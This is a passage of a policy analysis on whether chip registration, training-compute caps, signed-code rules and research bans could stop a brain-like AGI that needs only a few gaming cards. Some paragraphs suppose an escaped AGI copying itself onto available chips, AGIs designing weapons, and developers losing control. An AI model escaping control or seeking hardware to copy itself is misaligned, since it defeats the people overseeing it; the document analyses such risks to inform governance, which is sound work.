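Scher and colleagues set the training limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would take, and they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. The upper limit would already have ruled out some models well behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The 16-chip rule fits these limits reasonably well. At full speed, 16 H100s could pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴,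 so a small owner could easily break the lower limit in secret but would struggle to break the upper one.

Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like AGI, 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, falls between the two. The developer would therefore need approval, which inspectors would presumably refuse because they would allow only known methods. But the developer could train it in 46 days on 16 unmonitored H100s.

Scher and colleagues write that approaches other than deep learning would probably need much less compute, and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". Even ordinary progress would undermine it. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor would have to fall just as fast. A minimum of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and less than one after three. They would therefore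 restrict research as well as hardware.

### Registered chips that governments can switch off

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They set a limit on how capable AIs may be and raise it together.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). AI chip factories, buyers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Anyone reselling a chip would need permission. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers, and those that trained AIs would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China stop them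 at any time. Until that software is ready, cruder switches could be used.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors would find most of the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that each side could audit.

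The 98.5% estimate looks optimistic given the record of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3.5% of the roughly 19 million that existed by then. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. Nvidia's records may name the wrong owner for smuggled chips. The 98.5% estimate could still be right if most of them ended up in large Chinese data centres, where inspectors could count them without knowing how they got there. Even then, the other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

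Plan A's rules apply to a type of chip and have no minimum number. A laboratory with ten H100s would have to register them, though under the MIRI agreement it could keep them unmonitored. Alexander justifies this limit by arguing that AI chips are very different from ordinary hardware. An H100 costs about $40,000, and a large number of weaker chips is a poor substitute because of delays and limited memory. This is a good argument about training LLMs, but it would be weak if AGI could run on one or a few gaming cards, which the plan does not regulate for now.

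Plan A also accounts for algorithms that need less compute, mainly through a deadline. *Introducing Plan A* says that some easy measures could slow the development of such algorithms, but that stopping it completely could require a general economic slowdown or measures that look authoritarian. Alexander would rather achieve the agreement's purpose before small machines become dangerous.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running

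Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the Metaculus question about human-level AGI, would limit the largest systems and leave most owners unrestricted. His *How to not build AGI* (2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into an AI and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which it runs. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The training cap was higher than the compute used to train any AI at the time, and he would adjust it as people learned more about how ability depends on compute. A thousand H100s can do about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would reach the reporting threshold for training in just under four months. A system at the upper speed limit would also take just under four months to reach the training cap.

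The chips would help to enforce the caps. A regulator could license a chip to do a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop working unless the regulator renewed the licence. Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre notes that phones already use similar technology to block unapproved operating systems and to lock themselves when stolen.

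He designed the caps to prevent superintelligence, and he doubts that they would prevent AGI unless they were much lower. If a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a system within the speed limit could run 100,000 such minds. If each mind needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is close to what his argument about the brain's energy use suggests, the system could run 1,000.

Aguirre also acknowledges that better algorithms could make a cap on compute irrelevant. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that a cap wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable AIs followed the same trend. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in ten and a half years.

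For AGI, Aguirre relies more on liability. The developers of a highly capable, general and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it did, even without proof that they had been careless. In principle this would cover a brain-like AGI running on ten H100s. But Aguirre would also let developers apply for an exemption if their system used little compute. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware AGI needs, that exemption could go to one of the most dangerous systems in the world, so it would be safer to judge systems by their abilities alone.

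| Proposal | Where control begins | What it forbids | Byrnes's training run of 6.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 10²² FLOP of training | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, but possible on unmonitored chips |
| Plan A | Any AI chip | AIs above a capability limit that rises over time | Covered on AI chips but not on gaming cards |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | More than 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 160 times too small to report |

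### Why limit big clusters if small ones are enough

Limits on large clusters could delay the discovery of a low-compute algorithm, even if they couldn't contain it afterwards. Colossus 2 could finish the earlier example of a search with 1,000 training runs in about 12 hours, while 16 H100s would need 126 years. Under the MIRI agreement, a large company couldn't use its data centre for the search, since inspectors would allow only approved training methods.

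However, the agreement would still let companies run the AIs they already have. Those AIs could work out theories of learning, which people could then test on small clusters. Even inspectors who could tell whether chips were running AIs or training them might not know what the AIs were thinking about. Claude's part in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much an AI can contribute by reasoning, although a new learning algorithm would need more experiments than a proof does. Plan A would delay the search for such an algorithm less, because it lets companies keep training better models in licensed data centres.

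A shortage of chips could also make people look harder for methods that need fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 people are now looking for such a method, and a limit on clusters leads 2,000 more to join them. If each person can still run as many experiments as before, the search will go three times as fast. The limit will delay the discovery only if it cuts each person's experiments by more than a factor of three. The cut would be far larger than that if the method shows promise only on thousands of chips, but there would be no cut if it shows promise on a single graphics card.

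The objection is most serious if Byrnes is right that people will make the discovery with toy models. Many of the best ideas behind LLMs looked unimpressive at small scale, which gives some reason to doubt this. Still, the danger is real enough to affect how governments should design the limits. Scher and colleagues recognise that AI would keep improving through better algorithms if an agreement restricted only hardware. Plan A tries to reduce the incentive to look for such algorithms by letting companies improve their AIs with more chips. But if someone did find a low-compute algorithm, there would be many more chips to run it on.

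Fewer chips would mean fewer AGIs. If each AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at human speed, Colossus 2 could run about 1.5 million of them, and a cluster of 16 H100s could run about 16. Having so few copies would greatly slow an AGI that was trying to design weapons or build its own economy. But a cap on cluster size restricts training more than it restricts a population of AGIs. Training needs very fast connections between chips, and Alexander says the largest successful run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Finished AGIs could work together by sending each other text, as people do, so a thousand such clusters in different cities could run a group of about 16,000.

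Control over what large data centres run would be more useful against an AGI that had escaped. The AGI would probably look for chips to copy itself onto, and most of the world's AI chips would be in places where inspectors could detect it or governments could switch it off. This would help however little compute the AGI needed, but the switches would have to be kept secure, since anyone who took them over could shut down much of the world's AI, including any that was defending against an attack.

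If governments dismantled most large data centres, escaped AGIs would have fewer chips to use, but hidden chips would matter more. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs is insignificant in a world with 100 million GPUs, but it could be the most powerful project on Earth if the other GPUs were gone.

Limits would also take the largest companies out of the race, which may be the most likely to find the algorithm because they have the most money and the best AI agents. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others pause, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Those estimates assume that the next developer also needs a lot of hardware. If ten H100s are enough, any of thousands of universities and start-ups could be next, with no delay. Some researchers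 who lost access to large clusters might join them.

Uncertainty about Byrnes's view is another reason to support limits. If he is wrong and AGI needs a huge cluster, the limits will work more or less as intended. Someone who thinks he is 75% likely to be right would still see a 25% chance of getting the full benefit, plus whatever delay the limits bring if he is right.

But the drawbacks also apply in both cases. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. For someone who expected AGI to run on a gaming PC anyway, a halt lasting decades would sacrifice a great deal for the sake of insurance. Registering and inspecting chips without halting AI would do far less harm, and would give governments the records they needed to impose a halt later. It would also be easier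 to start soon, before people buy many more chips. For someone who takes Byrnes seriously, the case for a register is therefore much stronger than the case for a long halt.

### Whether chip controls would be oppressive

Alexander was replying to people who called Plan A a "global panopticon". He compares its rules with US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Doctors and patients face extra forms and occasional severe shortages, but the rules haven't turned the country into a police state. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

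His rough guess is that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent and move the industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance to the 95th. In a footnote, he gives his own estimate of the move as from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and reports that a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

Alexander also argues that the Trump administration has already adopted strict chip controls without anyone calling them dystopian, citing the customer checks, security requirements and laboratory tests in the January rule. The comparison is misleading because those conditions apply only to exporters who want to sell to China or Macau, and the rule made such sales easier. The bureau expected it to bring in about 100 more applications a year. An American company that buys H100s to use in the United States doesn't have to meet any of these conditions,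 but under Plan A it would have to register, accept inspections and let two governments switch off its chips.

A specialist in AI computing who played a leading part in advising the US government on chip exports argues that tight control over the world's chips could itself lead to a catastrophe, though the specialist accepts some export controls and customer checks. Whoever ran the system would have enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. To the specialist, this risk seems especially serious while many democracies are weakening.

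The critic also rejects the common comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium has two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure a country uses it only for electricity without watching what anyone does with the electricity. Chips have many uses, so controlling them means monitoring a lot of legitimate work. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded there probably isn't one.

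Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more likely to lead to dictatorship. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is good for people who expect superintelligence soon but weak for those who think it is far off, because the new controls would begin immediately.

The comparison with medicines works well for rules about who has the chips but less well for rules about how they are used, because inspectors don't monitor how patients use their pills at home and foreign governments can't stop the pills from working. Even so, a limit on the size of training runs would be less intrusive than the critic fears, because inspectors would need to know how much computing a data centre had done but very little about its purpose.

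That advantage disappears if a dangerous training run can be small. Inspectors would then have to examine the algorithm to tell a brain-like AGI from thousands of harmless programs of the same size. They would also have to visit tens of thousands of places instead of a few dozen, and could safely miss very few. Rules on medicines are useful even though people steal some of the pills, because each stolen pill can harm only a few people, whereas one missed training run could harm many.

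## Extending limits to consumer graphics cards and PCs

If a gaming card can run an AGI, rules that cover only data-centre chips leave millions of suitable machines in people's homes unregulated. Extending the rules to those machines would affect far more owners, most of whom only want to play games.

### How many cards there are

Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, so outsiders can only estimate how many powerful gaming cards exist. The 130,000 RTX 4090s that Byrnes mentioned in early 2023 were only the first few months' sales. Companies have recently sold roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, most of them much weaker than the 4090. If a card stays in use for six years, about 210 million are in use now. If one in fifty of those is at least as fast as an RTX 4090, about 4 million cards that powerful are in use.

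If six RTX 4090s equal one H100, 4 million of them equal about 700,000 H100s, or half of Colossus 2. If the other cards average a tenth of the RTX 4090's speed, they add the equivalent of another 3.4 million H100s. Based on these guesses, desktop graphics cards have about a tenth as much computing power as the world's AI chips.

Consumer graphics cards and PCs make up a shrinking share of total computing power. AI 2027 projected that the stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander expects consumer computing power to take until the mid-2030s to double, which is about 8% a year. But if each card can run an AGI, the number of cards matters much more than their share of computing power.

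Old hardware also stays useful for a long time. One critic of Plan A built a home computer in 2016 from cheap second-hand server parts and still uses it. Today's data-centre chips may reach homes the same way when companies replace them. If owners replace a sixth of their cards each year, a rule that covers only new sales will apply to half of the cards in use after three years.

### What export controls already cover

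American export controls cover the most powerful gaming cards, but loosely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied these controls before GPT-5 came out. According to its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, exporters needed a licence to send the cards to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could let them through under an exception for cards not designed or marketed for data centres.

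Chinese buyers were probably already using gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI projects. Workshops reportedly fitted the cards with better memory chips or rebuilt them for data centres, and resellers stockpiled them. IAPS simulated how many cards a determined Chinese buyer could collect by 2035, and found that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. Better enforcement would cut that number to about a third.

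Such a supercomputer could quickly reproduce GPT-4, but it would not be enough to keep up with the best models. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. They lose much of that advantage in large training runs, where IAPS expected a data-centre GPU to be about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. IAPS therefore recommended keeping the exemption for now, monitoring where the cards went and refusing exceptions to blacklisted companies.

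That advice makes sense if the danger is a rival LLM, but it would do little about an AGI that runs on one card. Cutting a stockpile of a million cards by two-thirds would still leave over 300,000.

### Licences and limits on ownership

Governments could license buyers. A buyer would show identification, the shop would record the card's serial number, and anyone reselling the card would have to update the record. This paperwork is manageable, since, as Alexander points out, his bank already has a record of who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. But police could use the records only to find out who owned a card, not what the owner ran on it, and cards sold before the rule would be missing.

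Regulators would also have to decide which cards need a licence. Nvidia's desktop cards for AI work are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips. A contributor to one draft treaty expects governments to class these cards as AI chips, but would leave the exact definition to a technical committee. IAPS warns that precise definitions are hard to write because chip designers adjust their products to fall just outside them.

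A limit on the number of cards per owner would target people who combine several. The 16-chip threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows as much matrix arithmetic as 96 RTX 4090s can do. A stricter limit of four cards per person would be a real obstacle if Cannell is right that a brain-like AGI needs the memory bandwidth of 100 cards, because the builder would need cards from 25 owners. Three owners would be enough at Carlsmith's best guess of 12 cards, and the limit would have no effect at Byrnes's figure.

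Owners might also pool their cards over the internet. Byrnes calculates that if a brain were divided among 400 chips, about a thousandth of its signals would cross between chips, or roughly 10¹¹ signals a second at human speed. That is 250 million a second for each chip, which a fast home fibre connection could carry if each signal took only one bit, an optimistic assumption. Learning at 100 times human speed would need a connection 100 times as fast, so a limit on ownership would hinder training an AI more than running it.

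### Allowing only signed code

A signed-code rule would control which programs a card runs, whoever owns it. A cryptographic signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file, but anyone can check it. The chip would contain the information needed for the check and would refuse to run a program without a valid signature. Changing a single byte of the program would make its signature invalid. Because the check happens inside the chip, the card wouldn't need to report anything about its owner.

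One proposal would apply this to AI chips that cost more than about $1,000. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599, so the rule would have covered it. But Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. If that held for gaming cards, the same performance would cost less than $1,000 within 16 months. To keep covering that performance, the rule would have to set a performance threshold instead of a price threshold, and it would then cover more and cheaper cards every year.

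The harder problem is deciding what to sign. Researchers write most AI programs with general tools such as PyTorch, which carry out whatever calculations the researcher describes. A regulator that signs such a tool without restrictions in effect approves almost any learning algorithm, but refusing to sign it would stop thousands of harmless projects. The regulator could sign a version that limits the size of a training run, but an AGI that fits on one card would do no more arithmetic per second than a demanding game, so someone would have to examine the algorithm itself.

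Locks on consumer hardware also tend to fail. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit. The mistake did little harm beyond annoying gamers who wanted cheaper cards. But if one card is enough for AGI, one published method of breaking the lock could unlock millions of cards.

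The rule might exempt ordinary processors (CPUs), which would preserve many people's freedom to program. Most CPUs are too slow to replace a GPU in training an LLM. The gap could be smaller for a brain-like algorithm, because GPUs handle sparse activity like the brain's poorly. In 2019 Chen and colleagues released SLIDE, a program that predicts which units of a neural network will respond to an input and skips the rest. On a 44-core CPU, it trained one network 3.5 times faster than a V100 GPU did with ordinary methods. Later work with Intel raised the advantage to as much as sevenfold. The method is not widely used and works only when few units are active, as is the case in the brain.

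### Cards that can't train AI

Chipmakers could instead remove the features that make gaming cards good at AI. They have a commercial reason to do so, since companies that need AI chips will then buy expensive ones. IAPS notes that Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and that its software licence forbids their use in data centres.

The obvious changes to consumer cards would hinder LLMs more than brain-like AGI. Removing the RTX 4090's matrix circuits would only halve its speed, to the figure Byrnes already uses. Slowing the links between cards would not affect an AGI that runs on a single card. Limiting memory would work better. A card with 8 GB could not hold an AGI that needed 10 GB, Byrnes's original estimate, and one that needed 100 GB would take 13 such cards. But games need memory too, and people can replace a card's memory chips, as the Chinese workshops have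 done.

It may not be possible to cleanly separate AI from other uses of GPUs. Many kinds of software use matrix multiplication, and film studios and engineers use large groups of GPUs for rendering and simulation. A participant in a debate on the forum LessWrong expects that in fifteen years almost any serious cluster will be able to train better models than today's.

### Quotas, slower progress and recalls

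Plan A wouldn't limit consumer hardware until output was on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments could then introduce a cap-and-trade system, in which they would issue permits for a fixed amount of computing power each year and chipmakers would trade them. Graphics cards would cost more, and companies would make fewer of them. Chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI would need no permits, so Alexander expects the higher prices to last only until companies had designed such chips. He adds that governments could skip the measure if AGI didn't cause an explosion in production.

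This would keep anyone from quietly collecting a large share of the world's consumer hardware, but not from buying one card. Even if permits cut sales of the most powerful cards by 90%, the 4 million already in use would remain.

Governments could also try to stop chips from improving. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that this is possible because advanced chips come from a few expensive factories that states could regulate or shut down. Gwern wanted to delay brain emulation, which needs enormous computing power. The argument doesn't apply to brain-like AGI if a card from 2022 is already enough. It applies better if Cannell is right that 100 cards are needed, because freezing the technology would keep the requirement there. The memory bandwidth of top gaming cards grew about fivefold between 2012 and 2022, and another decade at that pace would cut the requirement to 20 cards.

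The effect of any such freeze depends heavily on when it starts. A member of the AI Futures Project ran the group's forecasting model on the assumption that computing power for AI research and training stopped growing at the start of 2027. The date when AI could automate programming moved from 2030 to 2039. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the date moved only to March 2031. The model assumes that progress depends on computing power roughly as it has with LLMs, so it may not predict when a brain-like algorithm would arrive.

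Another proposal, a variant of Plan A, would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. One of Plan A's authors, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, called the variant one of about five plans that can compete with the original.

A recall, which no major proposal recommends, would cover the cards that every other measure misses. Buying back 4 million RTX 4090s at their launch price would cost $6.4 billion, little more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Getting people to hand them over would be harder. If owners returned 95% of the cards, 200,000 would remain, and anyone planning to build an AGI would presumably keep theirs. A recall would also have to include weaker cards if Byrnes's further factor of 100 is even partly right.

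### Why Plan A leaves today's devices alone

Alexander argues that consumer hardware is not yet a problem. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He says the Chinese government might be able to enlist that many, but not in secret. He also says the largest decentralised training run, which used proper AI chips in many locations, reached 0.1% of frontier scale.

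Pooling home computers to train a model is hard because they have to keep exchanging updates to it. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it once at 100 megabits a second takes 85 minutes, while an H100 can read that much from its memory in a fiftieth of a second. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, had over two million devices at its peak in March 2020. Together they did about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which 1,200 H100s could match at the lower precision common in AI.

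Methods are improving, however. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that this kind of training could undermine assumptions behind compute governance, though export controls would still be useful.

Both of Alexander's figures depend on how much compute a frontier model takes. The table scales Plan A's estimate down to smaller runs, assuming that a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that the number of devices falls in proportion to the compute.

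| Training run | FLOP | Devices needed per million in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 10²⁷ | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Twenty years at Cannell's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Largest decentralised run so far (0.1% of frontier) | 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 |
| Twenty years at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²³ | 30 to 60 |
| Twenty years at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² | 3 to 6 |

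The decentralised run that Alexander finds reassuringly small would therefore have used enough computing to train 16 brain-like AGIs at Byrnes's figure. It would also have been enough at Carlsmith's figure. As the frontier grows, 0.1% of it becomes a larger amount of computing. A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce its last system, and 0.1% of that is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

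Plan A's trigger for cap-and-trade has a related weakness. It depends on how much consumer hardware companies make, but halving the compute that a dangerous AI needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would halve in under eight months. Plan A tries to slow that decline, so the trigger may work as long as the rest of the plan does, but it would give no warning of a sudden discovery that lowered the requirement.

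### How invasive the limits would have to be

In 2026 Adam Scholl started an argument on LessWrong by writing that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He worried that people who want to halt AI tend to avoid the subject. Scholl favours banning AI data centres, because today's training is so inefficient that controls about as light as international nuclear inspections could delay superintelligence by years or even decades. He thinks preventing it for centuries would require screening what happens on every laptop, and perhaps in every brain. He doesn't rule out doing that without violating people's rights, but he isn't confident anyone will find a way in time.

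His main opponent, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought such extreme measures could be over 100 years away. He argued that countries could stop improving chips if they became too powerful, or stop research on algorithms if they became too efficient. Either step would give engineers decades to design hardware that blocks dangerous programs without spying on its owner. Habryka also proposed the signed-code rule for chips above $1,000, and doubted it would change anyone's life much, since phones and games consoles already run only signed code.

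Nick Tarleton objected that a signed-code rule would affect far more people than nuclear controls do. Phone makers choose to lock their products, and people who dislike locked phones can buy an unlocked computer, whereas the signed-code rule would be a legal requirement. Tarleton accepted that the rule would be much less invasive if ordinary CPUs stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply.

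Another participant thought 100 years was far too long. With better algorithms and laptop chips designed for AI, they thought it more likely that something beyond today's frontier could be trained in 10 to 15 years on hardware barely large enough to count as a data centre. Habryka replied that governments wouldn't need a surveillance state to keep people from buying more than $1 million of advanced chips. That limit would work against clusters of a few dozen H100s, but not against the ten that Byrnes has in mind, which cost about half a million dollars.

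As Tarleton noticed, the disagreement is mainly about how people would discover an efficient algorithm. Habryka was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because the discovery would need work on that scale at some point in the coming decades. If so, governments can stop the search by controlling companies, and laptops never become dangerous. Tarleton thinks it more likely that someone will find a much more efficient approach through theory alone, in which case the search could continue in places that no chip rule affects.

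Tarleton reads Byrnes as predicting that a single PC will be enough after more expensive experiments elsewhere, and Scholl as predicting that those experiments won't be needed either. Byrnes's own account is between the two. He expects researchers with toy models to find the algorithm, and allows about three years of wider work before a gaming PC can run it.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about what to do if Byrnes is right. Habryka called a sudden gain in training efficiency the big "if", and said it might justify giving up substantial civil liberties as a hedge. But he thinks it more likely that no such gain will occur, and he would first take the basic steps that help in that case.

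### Freedom, privacy and other uses

Supporters of strict limits can argue that they are worth having even if many people get around them, because most of the danger would come from careless people. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a safe reward function, so a well-meaning hobbyist could lose control of an AGI as easily as a criminal. A lock that experts can break would still stop most hobbyists. In the earlier example, 20,000 groups had an 18% chance of causing at least one disaster in a year. If a lock made 95% of them give up, the risk would fall to 1%.

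They can add that people have already accepted similar intrusions for smaller reasons. Alexander describes a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the police. A chip that checks signatures and reports nothing is arguably less intrusive than a chatbot company that reads troubling messages.

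That example also shows why people might want a powerful computer at home. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own card can ask it about an illness or a government without any company reading the question. If cards became scarce or locked, more people would have to use services whose operators can monitor them and cut off their access. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data, but a government could adopt the hardware limits without that protection.

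Whoever signs the code would also decide what software people may write. The owner of the 2016 computer is frightened of hardware that restricts what its owner can do, not of losing a laptop or phone. A student trying out an unusual program would need permission before knowing whether it worked. Officials could refuse a program because it competed with a favoured company or hid messages from the police. The system would be hard to remove because it would be built into nearly every new machine. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that spreading AI development over many owners could reduce harmful concentrations of power and let people train models on private data without sharing it.

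The argument from carelessness is strong if the chance of AGI on one card in the next few years is high. But it depends on a lock that can distinguish dangerous learning algorithms from harmless ones, and nobody can write that test before knowing what the dangerous one looks like. Until then, a signing authority could only refuse everything unfamiliar, which would put nearly the full burden on programmers and scientists while giving the least assurance of safety.

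### Acting now or waiting

Alexander thinks it is reasonable for strong action to remain speculative while the threats are speculative too. He expects governments to adopt Plan A only when the danger is obvious, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and wants them to take cheap, reversible steps before then. Waiting works for data centres, which inspectors can find at any time, but less well for gaming cards. The clearest evidence that one card is enough for AGI would be a published algorithm, and by then people would have both the algorithm and the cards.

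If governments began to require locked cards on the day of publication, half of the cards in use would still be unlocked three years later, when Byrnes expects a gaming PC to be enough for brain-like AGI. The actual share would be higher, because companies take years to design a new chip and people who expected the rule would buy early.

Even so, strict limits now would be a poor precaution. A recall or a ban on unsigned code would immediately burden millions of people, and the best-known argument that one card is enough for AGI depends on an algorithm nobody has written. Governments would also use up political support that they need for registering data-centre chips, which would help under a much wider range of estimates of how much compute AGI needs.

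Preparing for limits on consumer cards is easier to justify than imposing them now. Governments could count sales of powerful cards, treat desktop cards made for AI as AI chips, and fund research on locks that protect privacy. They could go further and require new cards to contain a lock that stays off. This would remove most of the delay in imposing limits later, but a future government could turn the locks on for its own reasons, so the system would need safeguards such as a key divided among several independent bodies.

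They could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify more. A good warning sign would be a program that learned language from about 100 million words, as a child does, using only a few gaming cards and no help from larger models. It would show that a far more efficient way of learning exists and that small groups can use it, even though the program itself would fall well short of AGI.

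## Restricting research instead of hardware

If one gaming card is enough for AGI, millions of people already have the hardware and lack only the algorithm, which they could get from a single paper. Governments would then have to control what researchers discover and publish. Ideas are much easier to smuggle than chips. A learning algorithm a hundredth as long as the human genome would take up 7.5 megabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can send in under a second. A researcher might also be able to memorize the essential part.

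*Why a research ban?*, part of the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the whole boom in LLMs to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if another paper made powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be more onerous and would fail sooner. They conclude that research on more efficient algorithms is dangerous in itself.

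### What the MIRI agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the source of the 16-chip rule, would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways of training AI on scattered machines outside monitored sites, or of evading the limits on training compute
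- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and could revise those decisions as the field developed. Nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Developers could still build AI for a specific purpose, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

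The agreement restricts research because better algorithms "lower the bar to train a potentially lethal AI" (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026), and the compute needed may drop suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline but might get no warning of a sudden drop.

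The agreement is less strict about brain-like AGI than an earlier draft was. Article VIII of that draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, along with training methods designed for consumer hardware. The newer text covers other kinds of AI only if the research would be a material advance towards ASI, and its notes only leave open whether to add brain-inspired AI later. This spares many harmless projects, but Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until it is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work away from ASI. A committee that waited for clear signs of danger could easily act too late. Much of neuroscience would presumably stay legal too, and Byrnes thinks AI researchers could find missing details there.

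It is also hard to write a rule that separates AGI research from other computer science. One LessWrong commenter suggested banning any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This test fits Byrnes's idea of a general learning method, but officials could apply it only after someone had built the system. One of the people who wrote the agreement replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

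### How governments would enforce it

Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier draft, in Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have tracked researchers' whereabouts.

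How practical it is to restrict research depends on who could make the discovery. Governments could plausibly keep track of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and perhaps much of the group of about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a government could not interview them all.

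*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying such a ban. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the LLMs Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Searching for hardware would therefore miss much of the research that makes LLMs better, even if Byrnes is wrong about AGI.

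Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Rewards should work well against a company with hundreds of employees, but a researcher working alone has no colleagues who could report the project.

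Inspectors could also check training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A group that secretly invented a better algorithm might then be unable to use it at scale. This safeguard would be strong against most improvements to LLMs but weak against an algorithm that needs only ten H100s.

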